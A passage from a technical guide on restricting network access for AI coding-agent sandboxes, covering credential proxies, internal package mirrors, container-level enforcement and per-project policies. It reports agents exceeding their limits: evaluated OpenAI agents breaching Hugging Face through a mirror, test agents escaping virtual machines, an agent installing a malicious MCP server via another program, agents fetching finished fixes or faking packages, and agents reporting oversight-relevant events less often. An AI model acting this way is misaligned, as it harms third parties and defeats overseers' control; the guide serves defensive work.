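Anthropic's git proxy, described in the first section, checks the contents of each git operation before it attaches the real token, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Anthropic's current documentation adds that requests to GitHub's API and for release files work only for repositories attached to the session. Commands that look for a GitHub token find the placeholder `proxy-injected`, but if a user sets a real token in the environment settings, it goes into the sandbox unchanged. Anthropic's GitHub proxy is independent of the session's network level, so git operations still work when an administrator chooses "None".

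The model provider's key should be handled the same way. In Houlamy and colleagues' system, a separate relay adds this key to requests and by default forwards only requests for model output. Without this restriction, the agent could use the provider's other features, such as file storage on a shared account or a web search that runs on the provider's servers and bypasses the egress proxy.

Credential injection is straightforward when a token goes in a standard header, but it doesn't suit every service. Some cloud services require the client to sign each request with its secret, and databases often use protocols that a web proxy can't read. Storing credentials together in the proxy also makes it an attractive target, so it should hold only the ones that current projects use.

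Source code has to be inside the sandbox because the agent needs to read it, so a company mainly worried about its code gets more from restricting uploads and limiting outgoing data than from moving keys out of the sandbox. A company whose sandboxes hold production keys should move those keys out first.

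## Serving packages from an internal mirror

When `pypi.org` is on the allowlist, every install connects the sandbox to a public service. An internal mirror keeps copies of public packages and connects to that service in place of the sandbox, so the sandbox's allowlist can shrink to one internal address.

### One install request

Suppose an agent is working on the currency converter from the section on pinning, and wants `responses`, a library that imitates web replies in tests. It runs `pip install responses`, and the install goes roughly like this:

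1. pip asks the mirror which versions of `responses` exist.
2. The mirror checks the sandbox's credential and looks in its store for a recent copy of the list. If it has none, it requests the list from PyPI.
3. The mirror removes any versions that the company's rules forbid, changes the download links to point to itself, and returns the list.
4. pip picks a version and requests the archive.
5. If the archive is in the store, the mirror returns it. Otherwise the mirror downloads it from PyPI, saves a copy, and then returns it.
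6. pip installs the package and repeats the process for each of its dependencies.

The mirror can keep an archive indefinitely, because a published file on PyPI doesn't change. It has to refresh the list of versions regularly, or new releases will never appear. If the lockfile has a hash for the package, pip can detect an archive that the mirror has altered. A package the agent is adding for the first time has no hash in the lockfile, so pip has to trust the mirror.

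Each package manager has a setting that points it to the mirror: `index-url` for pip, `registry` for npm and `GOPROXY` for Go. Go's default value ends in `direct`, which makes the `go` command contact the code host directly when the proxy lacks a module. An administrator should remove that word, since in a closed sandbox the attempt only produces a confusing error. The agent can change any of these settings, so they don't confine it. For this reason, Liu and colleagues rely on the network layer for containment and let their sandboxes contact little besides a package proxy and the connection back to the training system.

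### What the organisation gains

If the mirror already has a package, installing it sends nothing outside the company. If it doesn't, the mirror sends its own request to the registry, leaving out anything a sandboxed program put in the headers, parameters or body of the original request. The new request still includes the package name, which a program could use to carry data, so fetching on demand limits leaks but doesn't prevent them. Refusing package names that nobody has approved stops programs from leaking data this way.

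An internal mirror also simplifies the firewall rule. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the sandboxes in which DeepSeek trains its agents. Each task gets network permissions by domain or by mirror service, so a task can have PyPI without npm. The system enforces these permissions by filtering on IP address, port and protocol. Such filtering works better for a mirror, which can have a fixed internal address, than for a public registry, which often shares its addresses with unrelated websites.

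The mirror also records all installs in one log. Reflection, a company that trains open-weight models, attributes every logged request to a particular sandbox, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). When a registry withdraws a malicious release, an administrator with such a log can find the sandboxes that downloaded it and replace the keys they held. The administrator also has to delete the mirror's copy.

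The same persistence is useful for ordinary packages. An old branch still builds if its packages are in the store, even when PyPI is down or a maintainer has deleted a version the branch needs.

The mirror can also enforce the package age limit where the agent can't change it. It should leave recent versions out of the list in step 3. If it lists them and refuses the archive in step 5, pip will choose the newest version and the install will fail, even though a slightly older version might have worked. Someone needs the authority to make exceptions for urgent security fixes.

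If a mirror combines a company's own packages with public ones, an outsider can publish a public package under the name of a private one, and the mirror may serve it instead. The mirror should get any package with a private name only from the private source.

OpenAI uses this arrangement in ChatGPT. Willison (2026) found in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* that code in the container couldn't make web requests, but pip and npm could install packages through curated internal proxies. The container also had a separate tool for downloading files from selected public URLs.

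A company that rents its agents from a vendor may find it harder to use its own mirror. The vendor's sandboxes are outside the company's network, so the company would have to either expose the mirror to the internet behind a login or run the agents on its own machines.

### Live mirrors and fixed snapshots

The mirror in the example is live, meaning it fetches whatever a sandbox requests. A snapshot mirror serves only packages collected earlier and reports everything else as missing.

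| | Live mirror | Snapshot mirror |
|---|---|---|
| A package nobody anticipated | Available at once | Missing until someone adds it |
| A malicious release from this morning | Available unless a rule blocks it | Absent |
| The same unpinned install in six months | May select newer versions | Selects the same versions if the snapshot is the same |
| Internet connection while agents work | Needed | Not needed |

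A live mirror can offer far more than published releases. Zarov and colleagues found that Go's public module proxy serves any later commit of a project as its own version, and that copies of the project under other owners carry the same version tags. In their training tasks, an agent could therefore download the finished fix as if it were a dependency. For a company, the larger concern is that a live Go mirror without an approved list lets the agent reach almost any public repository, including one an attacker has written for agents to read.

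A scheduled job can create a snapshot by gathering every package listed in the company's lockfiles, applying the age limit, scanning the remaining packages and publishing them under a date. Keeping earlier snapshots lets old branches build.

Lockfiles don't show which new packages agents will try to install. Zarov and colleagues' egress proxy has an audit mode that logs the requests a policy would block but lets them through. Running it for a few weeks in sandboxes that contain nothing valuable would show which extra packages belong in the collection.

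When a package is missing, a mirror can refuse immediately, give the reason, and explain how to request the package. Zarov and colleagues' proxy returns an immediate refusal with the reason, so that tools fail at once instead of hanging. Without such a reply, the agent may spend an hour trying other sources, or write its own substitute, as most of the agents in Matter's experiments did.

Like lockfiles, snapshots need regular updates. A weekly refresh would suit most teams if they can add a security fix in between.

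### Redirecting requests without the agent's cooperation

In Reflection's system, a component outside each sandbox processes all of the sandbox's network traffic and forwards only what the policy allows, so the system doesn't depend on the agent using the right settings. The policy can send requests for a public registry to an internal mirror or a selected snapshot. If an agent deletes the mirror's address from pip's configuration and pip contacts `pypi.org` instead, the request can still go to the mirror.

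The allowed traffic then passes through a shared service, which caches replies and keeps the log. Redirecting encrypted requests this way causes the certificate problems described in the previous section, so Reflection preconfigures the common package managers to trust its own certificate authority. Reflection acknowledges that some traffic still reaches outside services.

In Liu and colleagues' two SWE-bench evaluations, the agent had no network access while it worked. During grading, they provided a dependency proxy for SWE-bench Pro, because some projects' tests need packages that aren't on disk, but not for SWE-bench Verified. A company could similarly give its test pipeline access to the mirror and its agents none, as long as the agents can run most tests without it.

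All these systems run huge numbers of sandboxes to train or test models, and they show that mirrors work at that scale. Their designers worry about cheating and overloaded registries at least as much as about stolen code, and none of them measures how much data theft a mirror prevents.

### The mirror's own internet connection

A live mirror moves the internet connection from the sandbox to a server that every sandbox can contact. Anyone who takes control of that server also gets its connection. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached the internet through such a service and then compromised systems at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

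According to OpenAI's August incident report, the containers in its research environment were supposed to install packages from internal mirrors instead of contacting public registries directly. Like other companies that run mirrors, OpenAI wanted to allow necessary installs while reducing outside access and making the installs more reliable.

The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability. An agent fixing a currency converter has much less reason to attack the mirror, but malicious packages run in the same sandbox and could also attack it.

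OpenAI's report announces that high-risk workloads on its research network may no longer have direct or transitive internet access. Access is transitive when a sandbox can contact a server that can contact the internet, such as any live mirror. These workloads may use only a service with cached internet content, and only for workflows that need it. OpenAI decides case by case whether other research workloads may use that service, including to fetch live pages.

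OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk code, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. If one fails, the other should still block the traffic. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can contact, so that none of them offers a less protected way out.

These changes disrupted OpenAI's research. OpenAI says it paused its frontier models in research clusters right after the incident, wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one at a time, which took substantial resources and caused delays.

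Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October without live internet access. Agents that need to practise browsing use an "offline world" of indexed and cached web pages. The company's own test agents still found ways out of the virtual machines. OpenAI says it has fixed these, but the escapes show that even a sandbox with no internet connection needs a second layer around it.

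### Rules for hardening a mirror

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) recommends treating any internal service that an untrusted workload can contact as if it faced the public internet. Many companies protect internal servers much less carefully than public ones because they assume only employees can connect to them, so a mirror for agents needs stricter rules than a typical internal server.

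Each workload should have its own read-only credential, which works only for the packages its project needs and expires when the task ends. Liu and colleagues' package proxy requires a login and allows access only from the sandbox workload. If all sandboxes share one credential, it's hard to tell from the log which one made a request, and revoking the credential stops every build. Write access is more dangerous, because one compromised sandbox could upload a file that others then install.

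The company should also block any access to the mirror that builds don't need. As GitLab points out, a build client only downloads files and has no reason to contact the mirror's administration, configuration or token-renewal pages. A small gateway in front of the mirror can accept only GET and HEAD requests for package downloads, while administrators connect over a separate network. The gateway blocks all other requests even if the mirror's own permission checks have a flaw.

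These two rules aren't enough on their own. A few days before the July breach, OpenAI removed a shared credential from new workloads and restricted the types of request that agents could send to its mirror.

The mirror therefore needs its own egress policy, which allows connections only to the registries it serves. A separate firewall has to enforce this policy, because anyone who controls the mirror also controls its settings. The firewall should also stop the mirror from opening connections to the rest of the company's network. Houlamy and colleagues apply such rules to the proxy and the model relay in their grading system, so that neither can contact its host machine or any private address, even if compromised. A Go mirror should fetch public modules from the public module proxy, since fetching them from their original code hosts would require a much longer list of allowed destinations.

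A company that wants to rule out transitive access can split the mirror into two servers. The first, which sandboxes can't contact, downloads packages from the internet and copies the approved ones to storage. The second serves files from that storage and has no internet connection, so an agent that took it over would gain no route to the internet. Because the second server can't fetch a missing package, this design works only for snapshots.

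Monitoring a mirror should be fairly easy because its normal traffic is uniform. GitLab describes that traffic as short connections, small downloads and requests that mostly succeed. It suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, and any request to an administrative page. Requests for missing packages will cause false alarms, since an agent that can't find a package often tries several others. A request to an administrative page should almost never happen by accident, so it justifies stopping the sandbox immediately.

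Staff need to be ready to act on those alerts. Axios reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI is now building tools that let responders quickly halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task.

The mirror's software also needs prompt updates. JFrog, which makes the mirror software that OpenAI used, has released fixes since the incident. The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that customers of JFrog's hosted service were already protected, while companies running their own copy had to install a fixed version. A hosted mirror gets fixes automatically, but the sandbox then needs a connection to a server outside the company. The firewall around the mirror matters more than updates because updates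 can't protect against a flaw that nobody has reported yet.

### Whether the agent needs a mirror at all

Some critics think OpenAI's setup shouldn't have included the mirror. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack, a technology news site, that a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary" for giving agents software packages. He thinks the agent should ask an operator outside the sandbox, either a person or another agent, to put the package in a read-only location.

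This is a strong argument for a test with a known set of tasks, because the organisers can find out in advance what most tasks need and install it, or save a prepared sandbox as described in the section on phase-gated access. A folder of packages has no login, no administration page and no internet connection, so an agent has much less to attack.

Preinstalling packages works less well when nobody knows which ones the agent will need. *Readie* (2026), a study of how to start sandboxes faster, examined 6,833 agent sessions and found that agents request new packages after their first turn, because they choose each step after seeing the output of the previous one. Sandboxes saved from earlier runs often could not be reused in later ones. The sessions came from agent benchmarks, data-science tasks and debugging, so an agent maintaining an application with a complete lockfile probably makes fewer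 unexpected requests.

Keirstead's operator could handle those requests, but a person can't answer thousands of sandboxes at once. An automated operator could, but if it downloaded whatever an agent asked for, it would be a live mirror with a language model passing on the requests. It would therefore need the same approved list and age limit as a mirror.

A read-only folder can hold the whole collection that a snapshot mirror would serve, not just one project's dependencies. pip can install from such a folder, as in the worked example on pinning, and Go accepts a `file://` address in `GOPROXY`. The agent can then add any approved package during a task without network access. Reflection already handles some container images in a similar way. It attaches the extra images a task needs, such as those for supporting services, to the sandbox as read-only storage, so the sandbox needs neither network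 access nor registry credentials to get them.

The folder has to be on, or attached to, every machine that runs sandboxes, and it keeps no log of who installed what. Packages that belong to one team need a separate folder, because a folder can't check a project's credential. For a company with a few dozen projects and mostly pinned dependencies, these drawbacks are less of a problem than running another server that agents can attack. A snapshot mirror is worth maintaining when many teams need different private packages or the company needs the log. A live mirror is hardest to justify for agents whose sandboxes hold production keys, because it would give them an indirect route to the internet through the mirror to get packages that someone could usually have approved the day before.

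## Leaving enforcement to the container

An allowlist or a mirror protects nothing if a program in the sandbox can bypass it and reach the internet directly. The agent program, the operating system, or something outside both has to block that traffic. A delegated policy leaves the blocking to the surrounding container.

### Four places to enforce a rule

Suppose an agent runs `pytest` on the currency converter, and a malicious package that the tests import tries to contact an unlisted server.

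The agent program can check the command before running it, but the command is just `pytest`. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a study of how such checks combine with sandboxes, says that this kind of check examines the text of the command. The package opens its connection later, in a process the check never covers.

The operating system can restrict the command while it runs. Codex does this with Seatbelt on macOS and with bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. The restriction also covers the processes the command starts, so it would stop the package.

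A container or virtual machine can apply one rule to everything inside it, including the agent program.

Finally, the network that connects the containers can block the traffic. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for running agents on Kubernetes, starts by blocking all traffic to and from agents and sandboxes. It then lets agents contact the cluster's name server, an internal gateway and a few named hosts, typically just the model's address. Sandboxes usually get no outside access.

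| Where the rule sits | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Tool calls, before they run | Whatever a permitted command does next |
| Operating system, around each command | The command and the processes it starts | Tool servers, hooks and the agent program itself |
| Container or virtual machine | Every process inside | Services elsewhere that act for the agent |
| Cluster network | Every container under the policy | Services elsewhere that act for the agent |

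### Tool servers and hooks

Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands. But the agent's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session) run directly on the host, according to Anthropic. An MCP server for a company's issue tracker would therefore have the machine's full network access, regardless of the sandbox's allowlist.

For this reason, Anthropic considers Claude Code's built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended runs. It tells users who skip permission prompts to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The runtime is a separate package that applies the built-in sandbox's operating-system restrictions to an entire program.

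An agent can also add a tool server where nobody expects one. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) asked an agent running in Pi, an open-source agent program, to install a malicious MCP server. Pi has no built-in support for MCP servers. The agent searched the disk, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. A network rule in Pi's settings wouldn't have applied to that server. A sandbox that limited which directories the agent could write to would have prevented the installation.

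When one boundary encloses the whole agent program, the program and all its commands share one allowlist, which has to include every host the program needs. Gore ran Claude Code inside an outer sandbox called nono and found that Claude Code's connection to the model dropped until the allowlist included `*.datadoghq.com`, the domains of the monitoring service Datadog. With that entry in place, a malicious package can also send data to Datadog.

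Using two layers avoids this. The container's allowlist includes the hosts Claude Code needs, and the built-in sandbox inside the container limits shell commands to a shorter list. Anthropic supports this arrangement, although unprivileged containers need the `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting.

Neither layer covers tools that run on the model provider's servers. Codex's web search normally uses an index of stored pages, but OpenAI switches the default to live pages when a user selects full access. An administrator who turns off Codex's sandbox because the container provides one will therefore also turn on live web search, unless the configuration sets `web_search` explicitly. The container can't block the search without also blocking the model, because the requests that trigger the search travel over the connection to the model.

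### Proxy variables and forced routing

Many command-line tools read the proxy's address from an environment variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. Setting it is an easy way to send pip's traffic through a proxy, but it affects only programs that read it. Liu and colleagues write that "Proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment", because the model can see and unset the variables. An agent might unset them innocently while trying to fix a failed download.

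Suppose the malicious package in the converter's tests ignores the variable and connects straight to a server's numeric address:

1. If the sandbox has an ordinary route to the internet, the connection succeeds. The proxy's log shows nothing, because the proxy never handled the request.
2. If a firewall drops all traffic except connections to the proxy, the attempt fails. The package can still try the proxy, which then applies the allowlist.

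A proxy therefore needs something underneath it that blocks direct connections. In AgentBouncer, Joos and Pradel use an operating-system rule that permits connections only to the proxy and to the loopback address, which programs on the same machine use to communicate with each other. They consider loopback traffic safe because it never leaves the development environment, but this holds only if no other program listening there forwards traffic outside. A container that shares its host's network needs particular care, because its loopback address leads to the host's services.

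Another method is a network namespace, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes their own network interfaces and routes. If the namespace has no route to the internet, a process can't gain direct access by unsetting the proxy environment variable. Houlamy and colleagues put the agent's environment on its own private network with at most two exits, the model relay and the egress proxy.

A firewall inside the sandbox works only while the agent's commands lack the privilege to change it. *Sandman* (2026) describes a service for training coding agents in which separate setup containers install the rules, and the container that runs the agent's commands can't alter them. With rules for both outgoing and incoming traffic, the median time to create a sandbox rose from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

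*Sandman* added the rules on incoming traffic after a test in which an unrelated container ran commands inside sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was blocked. The concern was tampering with the agents' grades. In a company, a neighbouring container with internet access could also run commands in the sandbox to read the source code and then send it out, without the sandbox ever opening a connection.

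According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's component outside each sandbox, described in the section on mirrors, opens a new connection for any traffic the policy allows and never passes the sandbox's own connections through. It works the same way whether the sandbox is a small virtual machine or a container under gVisor, a program that stands between the container and the host's operating system. This is useful because Reflection had to move some tasks from gVisor to virtual machines when software misbehaved. *Sandman*'s outbound rules use a packet filter that gVisor supports only partly, so moving to gVisor could mean rewriting them.

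The component also sends the sandbox's identity and policy with the traffic it forwards. A plain firewall at the edge of a company's network often lacks this information.

### Codex's external-sandbox mode

An agent program's own sandbox doesn't always work inside a container, because Docker or its host may block the operating-system features the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI advises configuring the container to provide the isolation and running Codex with full access. The full-access setting removes Codex's own file and network restrictions but doesn't record which restrictions the container applies.

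A mode called `ExternalSandbox` makes the delegation explicit. The description of the change that introduced it, pull request 8290 of December 2025, appears in a third-party mirror of Codex's code next to OpenAI's *Codex MCP Server Interface*. In this mode, Codex treats the filesystem as fully open, on the assumption that the container limits it. For the network, the program that starts Codex supplies one of two values:

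```
"sandboxPolicy": {
  "type": "external-sandbox",
  "network_access": "restricted"
}
```

The other value is `enabled`. Both values describe what the outside environment does. Setting `restricted` doesn't configure the container's firewall, and the description mentions no check that a firewall exists.

The mode is meant for products that embed Codex. They can set it through the app server, which OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes as the interface behind clients such as the VS Code extension. The document's example sets the approval policy to `never`, so no person reviews a command before it runs, and only the container limits what the command can do.

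The interface was experimental, and OpenAI reworked the sandbox code again in March 2026. Anyone relying on the mode should check how their installed version of Codex handles it.

### When the declared setting is wrong

The declared setting and the container's real one can disagree in two ways:

| Value given to Codex | Container's real network | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `restricted` | Closed | The policy works as intended |
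| `restricted` | Open | Builds and tests pass, and data can leave |
| `enabled` | Closed | Downloads fail, and the agent looks for workarounds |
| `enabled` | Open | The agent has full access, as declared |

Suppose a company moves its agents to a new cluster. A network policy in the old cluster blocked outgoing traffic, but nobody copied it to the new one. The company's product still starts Codex with `restricted`, though nothing now blocks outgoing traffic. No command fails as a result, and a few more tests may pass because the agents can now download packages missing from the container, so the company may not notice the mistake for months.

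Mistakenly blocking a download the agent needs wastes time and money, since the agent may retry it or write a fake package, as in Matter's experiments. But no data leaves, and people notice the mistake quickly because builds fail.

A mistake very similar to the first occurred in *Sandman*. In a live check, all six containers labelled as having no outbound access reached the internet, because only a patched version of the software that creates the containers installed the firewall rules. That software now refuses the label unless it installs the rules.

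A company using `ExternalSandbox` can do the same by having one deployment script manage both settings. The script applies the container's rule, confirms it is in force, and only then starts Codex with the matching value. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a framework for evaluating such environments, requires a record that a control was active during execution before anyone claims containment. A configuration file isn't such a record, but the start-up checks described in the next section can produce one.

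The mismatch can also arise when a sandbox fails to start. A GitLab flow, which is an automated agent job, runs without protection by default if its sandbox can't start. To make the job fail instead, an administrator has to turn on the setting described in the section on phase-gated access. The default lets jobs continue when a custom image lacks the sandbox program, but whoever wrote the network rules may wrongly believe they are being enforced.

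Anthropic's sandbox runtime fails closed. It does not start if its settings file is invalid, and it starts with network access blocked if the default file is missing. Because of the second case, Anthropic warns users that a clean start does not prove their settings loaded.

Codex's own network settings have a similar problem: a list of allowed domains in the configuration file is easy to mistake for an active rule. The list has no effect unless the `network_proxy` feature is on, and that feature is off by default. If command network access is on and the feature is off, commands can contact any address.

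### Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes is a free product that runs an agent in a small virtual machine and supplies the network policy from outside. Docker's *Policies* describes three starting points:

- **`allow-all`:** the sandbox can contact any host over the web.
- **`balanced`:** the sandbox can contact model providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services.
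- **`deny-all`:** the sandbox can contact nothing, not even the model, until someone adds a rule.

`balanced` has the weaknesses of any broad preset. For the converter, an administrator could start from `deny-all` and add three hosts for that sandbox alone:

```
sbx policy set-default deny-all
sbx policy allow network converter api.anthropic.com
sbx policy allow network converter "pypi.org,files.pythonhosted.org"
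```

Web traffic can leave the sandbox only through a proxy on the host. If a program ignores its proxy settings, a second, transparent proxy intercepts the request and applies the same rules, but it can't add credentials. Docker blocks UDP and ICMP, and no rule can allow them. Other non-web connections, such as SSH, need a rule for a specific IP address and port.

A process in the sandbox can also request that the host's browser open an address. This could bypass the proxy, so Docker applies the network policy before opening the address.

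*SideKernel* (2026), which introduces a rival sandbox for macOS, ran five networking tests on Docker Sandboxes and four other products, including SideKernel itself. Docker passed all five, including blocking traffic and allowing only listed hosts. The other four products passed three each. These results are credible because they rank the researchers' own product below Docker's. But the tests checked whether each feature exists and works, which is much easier than withstanding a determined attempt to get past the filter.

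When an allow rule and a deny rule both match, the deny rule wins, even if the allow rule is more specific. An organisation's central rules override local ones, and Docker ignores local rules altogether unless the organisation has delegated that type of rule. Without central rules, a developer can change the policy from the terminal while the agent works. Docker suggests `sbx policy reset` when changes don't take effect, but this deletes all the local rules, and the developer then has to choose a starting policy again and could choose `allow-all` if in a hurry.

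### When two filters collide

Adding an outer filter to an agent program that has its own can break both. Gore tried to apply nono's domain filter to Codex 0.139.0, which has an internal network proxy. Both programs tried to open their own proxy on the loopback address, which caused a fatal conflict. Adjusting nono's configuration didn't help, so Gore tested Codex without network filtering.

This was one pair of programs on one machine, so it doesn't show that nested filters always fail. Codex's `allow_upstream_proxy` setting, which is on by default, lets its sandboxed traffic pass through another proxy. In principle, Codex could check a request against its own list, then forward it to the company's proxy, which would check it against a second list.

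An outer filter is less likely to collide with an inner one if it runs outside the container, because a host proxy like Docker's, or a component like Reflection's, doesn't need to open a proxy on the same loopback address as the agent program. If the outer filter has to run alongside Codex, the simplest thing to try is leaving Codex's `network_proxy` feature off. The company then has only one filter, so it should confirm that this filter blocks traffic.

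Running two filters also makes errors harder to diagnose. If the company's proxy allows a host and Codex's doesn't, the install fails, but the company's log shows no refusal. Each filter's error messages should include that filter's name.

### The case for delegating

A single egress rule set on the container applies to every tool inside it. Without it, a company that uses Codex, Claude Code and Cursor would have to write the same policy in three formats, with three ways of matching subdomains, and repeat the work whenever a vendor changes its settings. The rule also covers new MCP servers and hooks inside the container automatically.

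A rule enforced outside the agent is also harder for the agent to change. The agent can often write to the project's configuration files and sometimes to its own. Gore's test version of Pi used an extension to the agent program to block two file-deletion commands, but Gore acknowledges that an agent could still delete files without the shell tool. A firewall on the host doesn't have this gap, because it acts on network traffic regardless of which tool produced it.

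OpenAI recommends also enforcing egress rules at a layer below Codex's proxy if hostile name servers are a concern. The proxy looks up a host name before allowing it and refuses names that resolve to private addresses. An attacker who controls the name server can return a public address for this check and a private one moments later. OpenAI says the check reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

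### The case against

An outer rule normally applies for the container's whole life, whether setup is running or the agent has taken over, so if setup needs PyPI, the agent gets PyPI too. Another program can signal when setup ends so that the rule can change. Zarov and colleagues change the proxy's policy at that point, and *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* describes coordinating security policy with the program that runs the training tasks. Docker's rules can also change while a sandbox runs, so a script could remove the PyPI rule after installation, provided it also deals with open connections. All of these approaches require somebody to write and maintain the link between the task and the container.

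The outer rule can't distinguish a useful request from a harmful one to the same host, either. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* describes a system that addresses this by giving the container no network access and having a guard in the agent program check each requested action. If the guard approves a web request, the agent program makes it from outside the container. This allows legitimate requests that a closed container would block, but the container offers no protection if the guard approves a harmful one.

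Investigating an alert is harder with only the container's logs. A firewall can record that a sandbox contacted an unusual host at 14:05, but not that the user had asked the agent to test that host's API. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the company combines security alerts from its machines with Codex's logs, which include the user's request, the tool results and the approval decisions. A company that leaves enforcement to the container should still collect the agent program's logs and label both those and the container's logs with the same task number.

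Turning off the inner sandbox also exposes everything else in the container. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including Codex's login credentials. It recommends this arrangement only for trusted repositories. Its example container has a firewall and includes bubblewrap, so Codex can keep its own sandbox where the container permits it. For most companies, keeping both layers is better than relying on the container alone, because a mistake in one layer doesn't immediately open the network.

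Delegation can also leave nobody responsible for the rule. The developer may assume the platform team has closed the network, while the platform team assumes the agent program still has its default sandbox. Vendors are fairly clear about which responsibilities they leave to the customer. For example, when an organisation routes Claude Code's cloud sessions to its own machines, Anthropic makes it responsible for isolation, egress control and git credentials.

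Anthropic also publishes an example development container with a firewall, but calls it a convention rather than an enforcement boundary, because Claude Code can also run outside it. A developer who finds the container slow can start the agent on a laptop, where the container's rules don't apply. To prevent this, the company has to control which software employees can install or run on their machines. Laptops and containers are often managed by different people.

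## Choosing a policy for a project and testing that it holds

An egress policy should depend on what the project's builds and tests download and what an attacker could gain from the sandbox. The three projects below, including their numbers, are invented to illustrate the choice.

### A public library with no secrets

A volunteer maintains an open-source Python library that reads calendar files. It has 15 locked dependencies, all on PyPI, and its tests run offline once those packages are on disk. An agent works on bug reports in a sandbox that the hosting service deletes after each task. The service keeps the push credential outside the sandbox. The token for publishing releases belongs to a separate workflow that needs the maintainer's approval.

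The vendor's preset allowlist, left on in every phase, is a better choice for this project than full access. Full access would be defensible, because a prompt injection could steal almost nothing, but the preset stops a hijacked agent from reaching most other people's servers. Its broad entries matter little when the sandbox holds no data worth stealing, and the maintainer doesn't have to keep a list up to date.

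This policy will occasionally block a page the agent needs. If a bug report cites a standard on an unlisted site, the maintainer can paste the relevant passage into the task. A security fix that isn't public yet needs a different policy, because the sandbox then holds a secret. The maintainer should work on it in a private copy of the repository, with the network closed while the agent runs.

### A private web service with browser tests

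A company has a JavaScript web application with 120 locked packages, four of which come from a private registry that requires a token. The tests start the application in the sandbox and click through it in a real browser. Setup therefore has to download the packages, the browser, and some system software, including the test database. The agent phase needs no downloads.

The sandbox holds the source code, the test data and, during setup, the registry token. The company lets setup contact four services: npm's registry, the private registry, the browser's download host and the Linux distribution's package servers. Only the download step gets the token, and the packages' install scripts run after the token is removed. The sandbox then loses network access for the builds, the tests and everything else the agent does.

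The tests still need the loopback address, because the browser uses it to connect to the application on the same machine. Web pages often load fonts, maps or analytics scripts from outside. In a closed sandbox, a page may wait for these until the test times out. The team can save the fonts in the repository and write local stand-ins for the rest.

Codex cloud blocks network access during the agent phase by default, but the company can't restrict access during setup. On its own machines, the company can restrict both phases, and an egress proxy can add the token to requests so that the token never enters the sandbox.

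This policy delays a task whenever the agent needs a new package. If agents do 40 tasks a week and two of them need new packages, those two wait for a person to approve the package and for setup to run again. That may take half an hour during the day, or until morning if the task runs overnight. Leaving npm's registry open to the agent would avoid the wait, but source code could then leak through it during all 40 tasks. Narrowing that route would take a decrypting proxy, and running one is more of a burden than two delays a week. At 20 delays a week, a read-only folder of approved packages would start to be worth maintaining.

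### A fleet for evaluating or training capable models

A laboratory starts 5,000 sandboxes a day to train and test highly capable models on coding tasks. It knows the tasks in advance, so it can put each task's packages into a container image before the run.

Much of the code is public, and the larger risks are that the model might look up published answers, tamper with its grades, or break into other systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Every service on an allowlist becomes part of the attack surface, and an agent, unlike conventional software, can reason about how to exploit it (InfoQ, 2026). This fleet should therefore contact as few services as possible, including internal ones.

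The laboratory builds the images in a separate cluster, which has internet access but never runs the models under test. Sandboxes in the main cluster can contact only a relay that forwards queries to the model. Extra packages come from read-only storage, and grading happens offline in a fresh container. Two independent layers block all other network traffic, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster network.

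The laboratory shouldn't count on the agents to report a gap in these defences. Zarov and colleagues tested their teams of agents in three scenarios that called for human oversight. The agents almost always refused to take harmful actions, but as training went on, they reported to humans less often in two of the scenarios, a takeover and a cyberattack. Zarov and colleagues suspect the cause was that training never rewarded such reports, though they didn't isolate it. Their 120-billion-parameter model was well short of the frontier, so a stronger model may behave differently. Either way, the laboratory should use the network logs to detect gaps.

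The fleet's policy is the most burdensome of the three. Someone has to either remove tasks that need a live service or record the service's replies. A package missing from the image hampers every run of a task that needs it until someone rebuilds the image.

| | Public library | Private web service | Evaluation or training fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it must fetch | 15 public packages | 120 packages, a browser, system software | Task images and their packages |
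| When | Setup, and later if needed | Setup only | Before the run, in a separate cluster |
| What it could lose | Very little of its own | Source code, registry token, test data | Control of other systems, valid grades |
| Setup policy | Preset allowlist | Four services, with the token for downloads only | Internet access in the image-building cluster only |
| Build policy | Preset allowlist | Closed | Closed |
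| Test policy | Preset allowlist, then a clean run in the usual pipeline | Loopback only, with live tests in a separate pipeline | Closed, with grading in a fresh container |
| Policy for the agent's other commands | Preset allowlist | Closed | Closed, apart from the model relay |
| Main cost | An occasional blocked page | A wait for each new package | Lost tasks, image rebuilds, two layers to maintain |

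### Finding the short list with audit mode

The four services in the web service's policy came from a guess about what setup downloads. A proxy in audit mode, like Zarov and colleagues', can check the guess because it logs the requests it would refuse but lets them through. With blocking on, an install usually stops at the first refusal, so a maintainer discovers the missing hosts one at a time. A single run in audit mode can find most of them.

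Auditing a network leaves it open, so the first run shouldn't involve an agent. A developer can instead run the setup script, the build and the full test suite on the reviewed main branch. This adds little risk if the company's ordinary test pipeline already has internet access. The laboratory should audit its tasks by running their known solutions rather than a capable model.

The log should record the phase and the command along with the host. For the web service, it might look like this:

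| Destination | Requests | Command | Decision |
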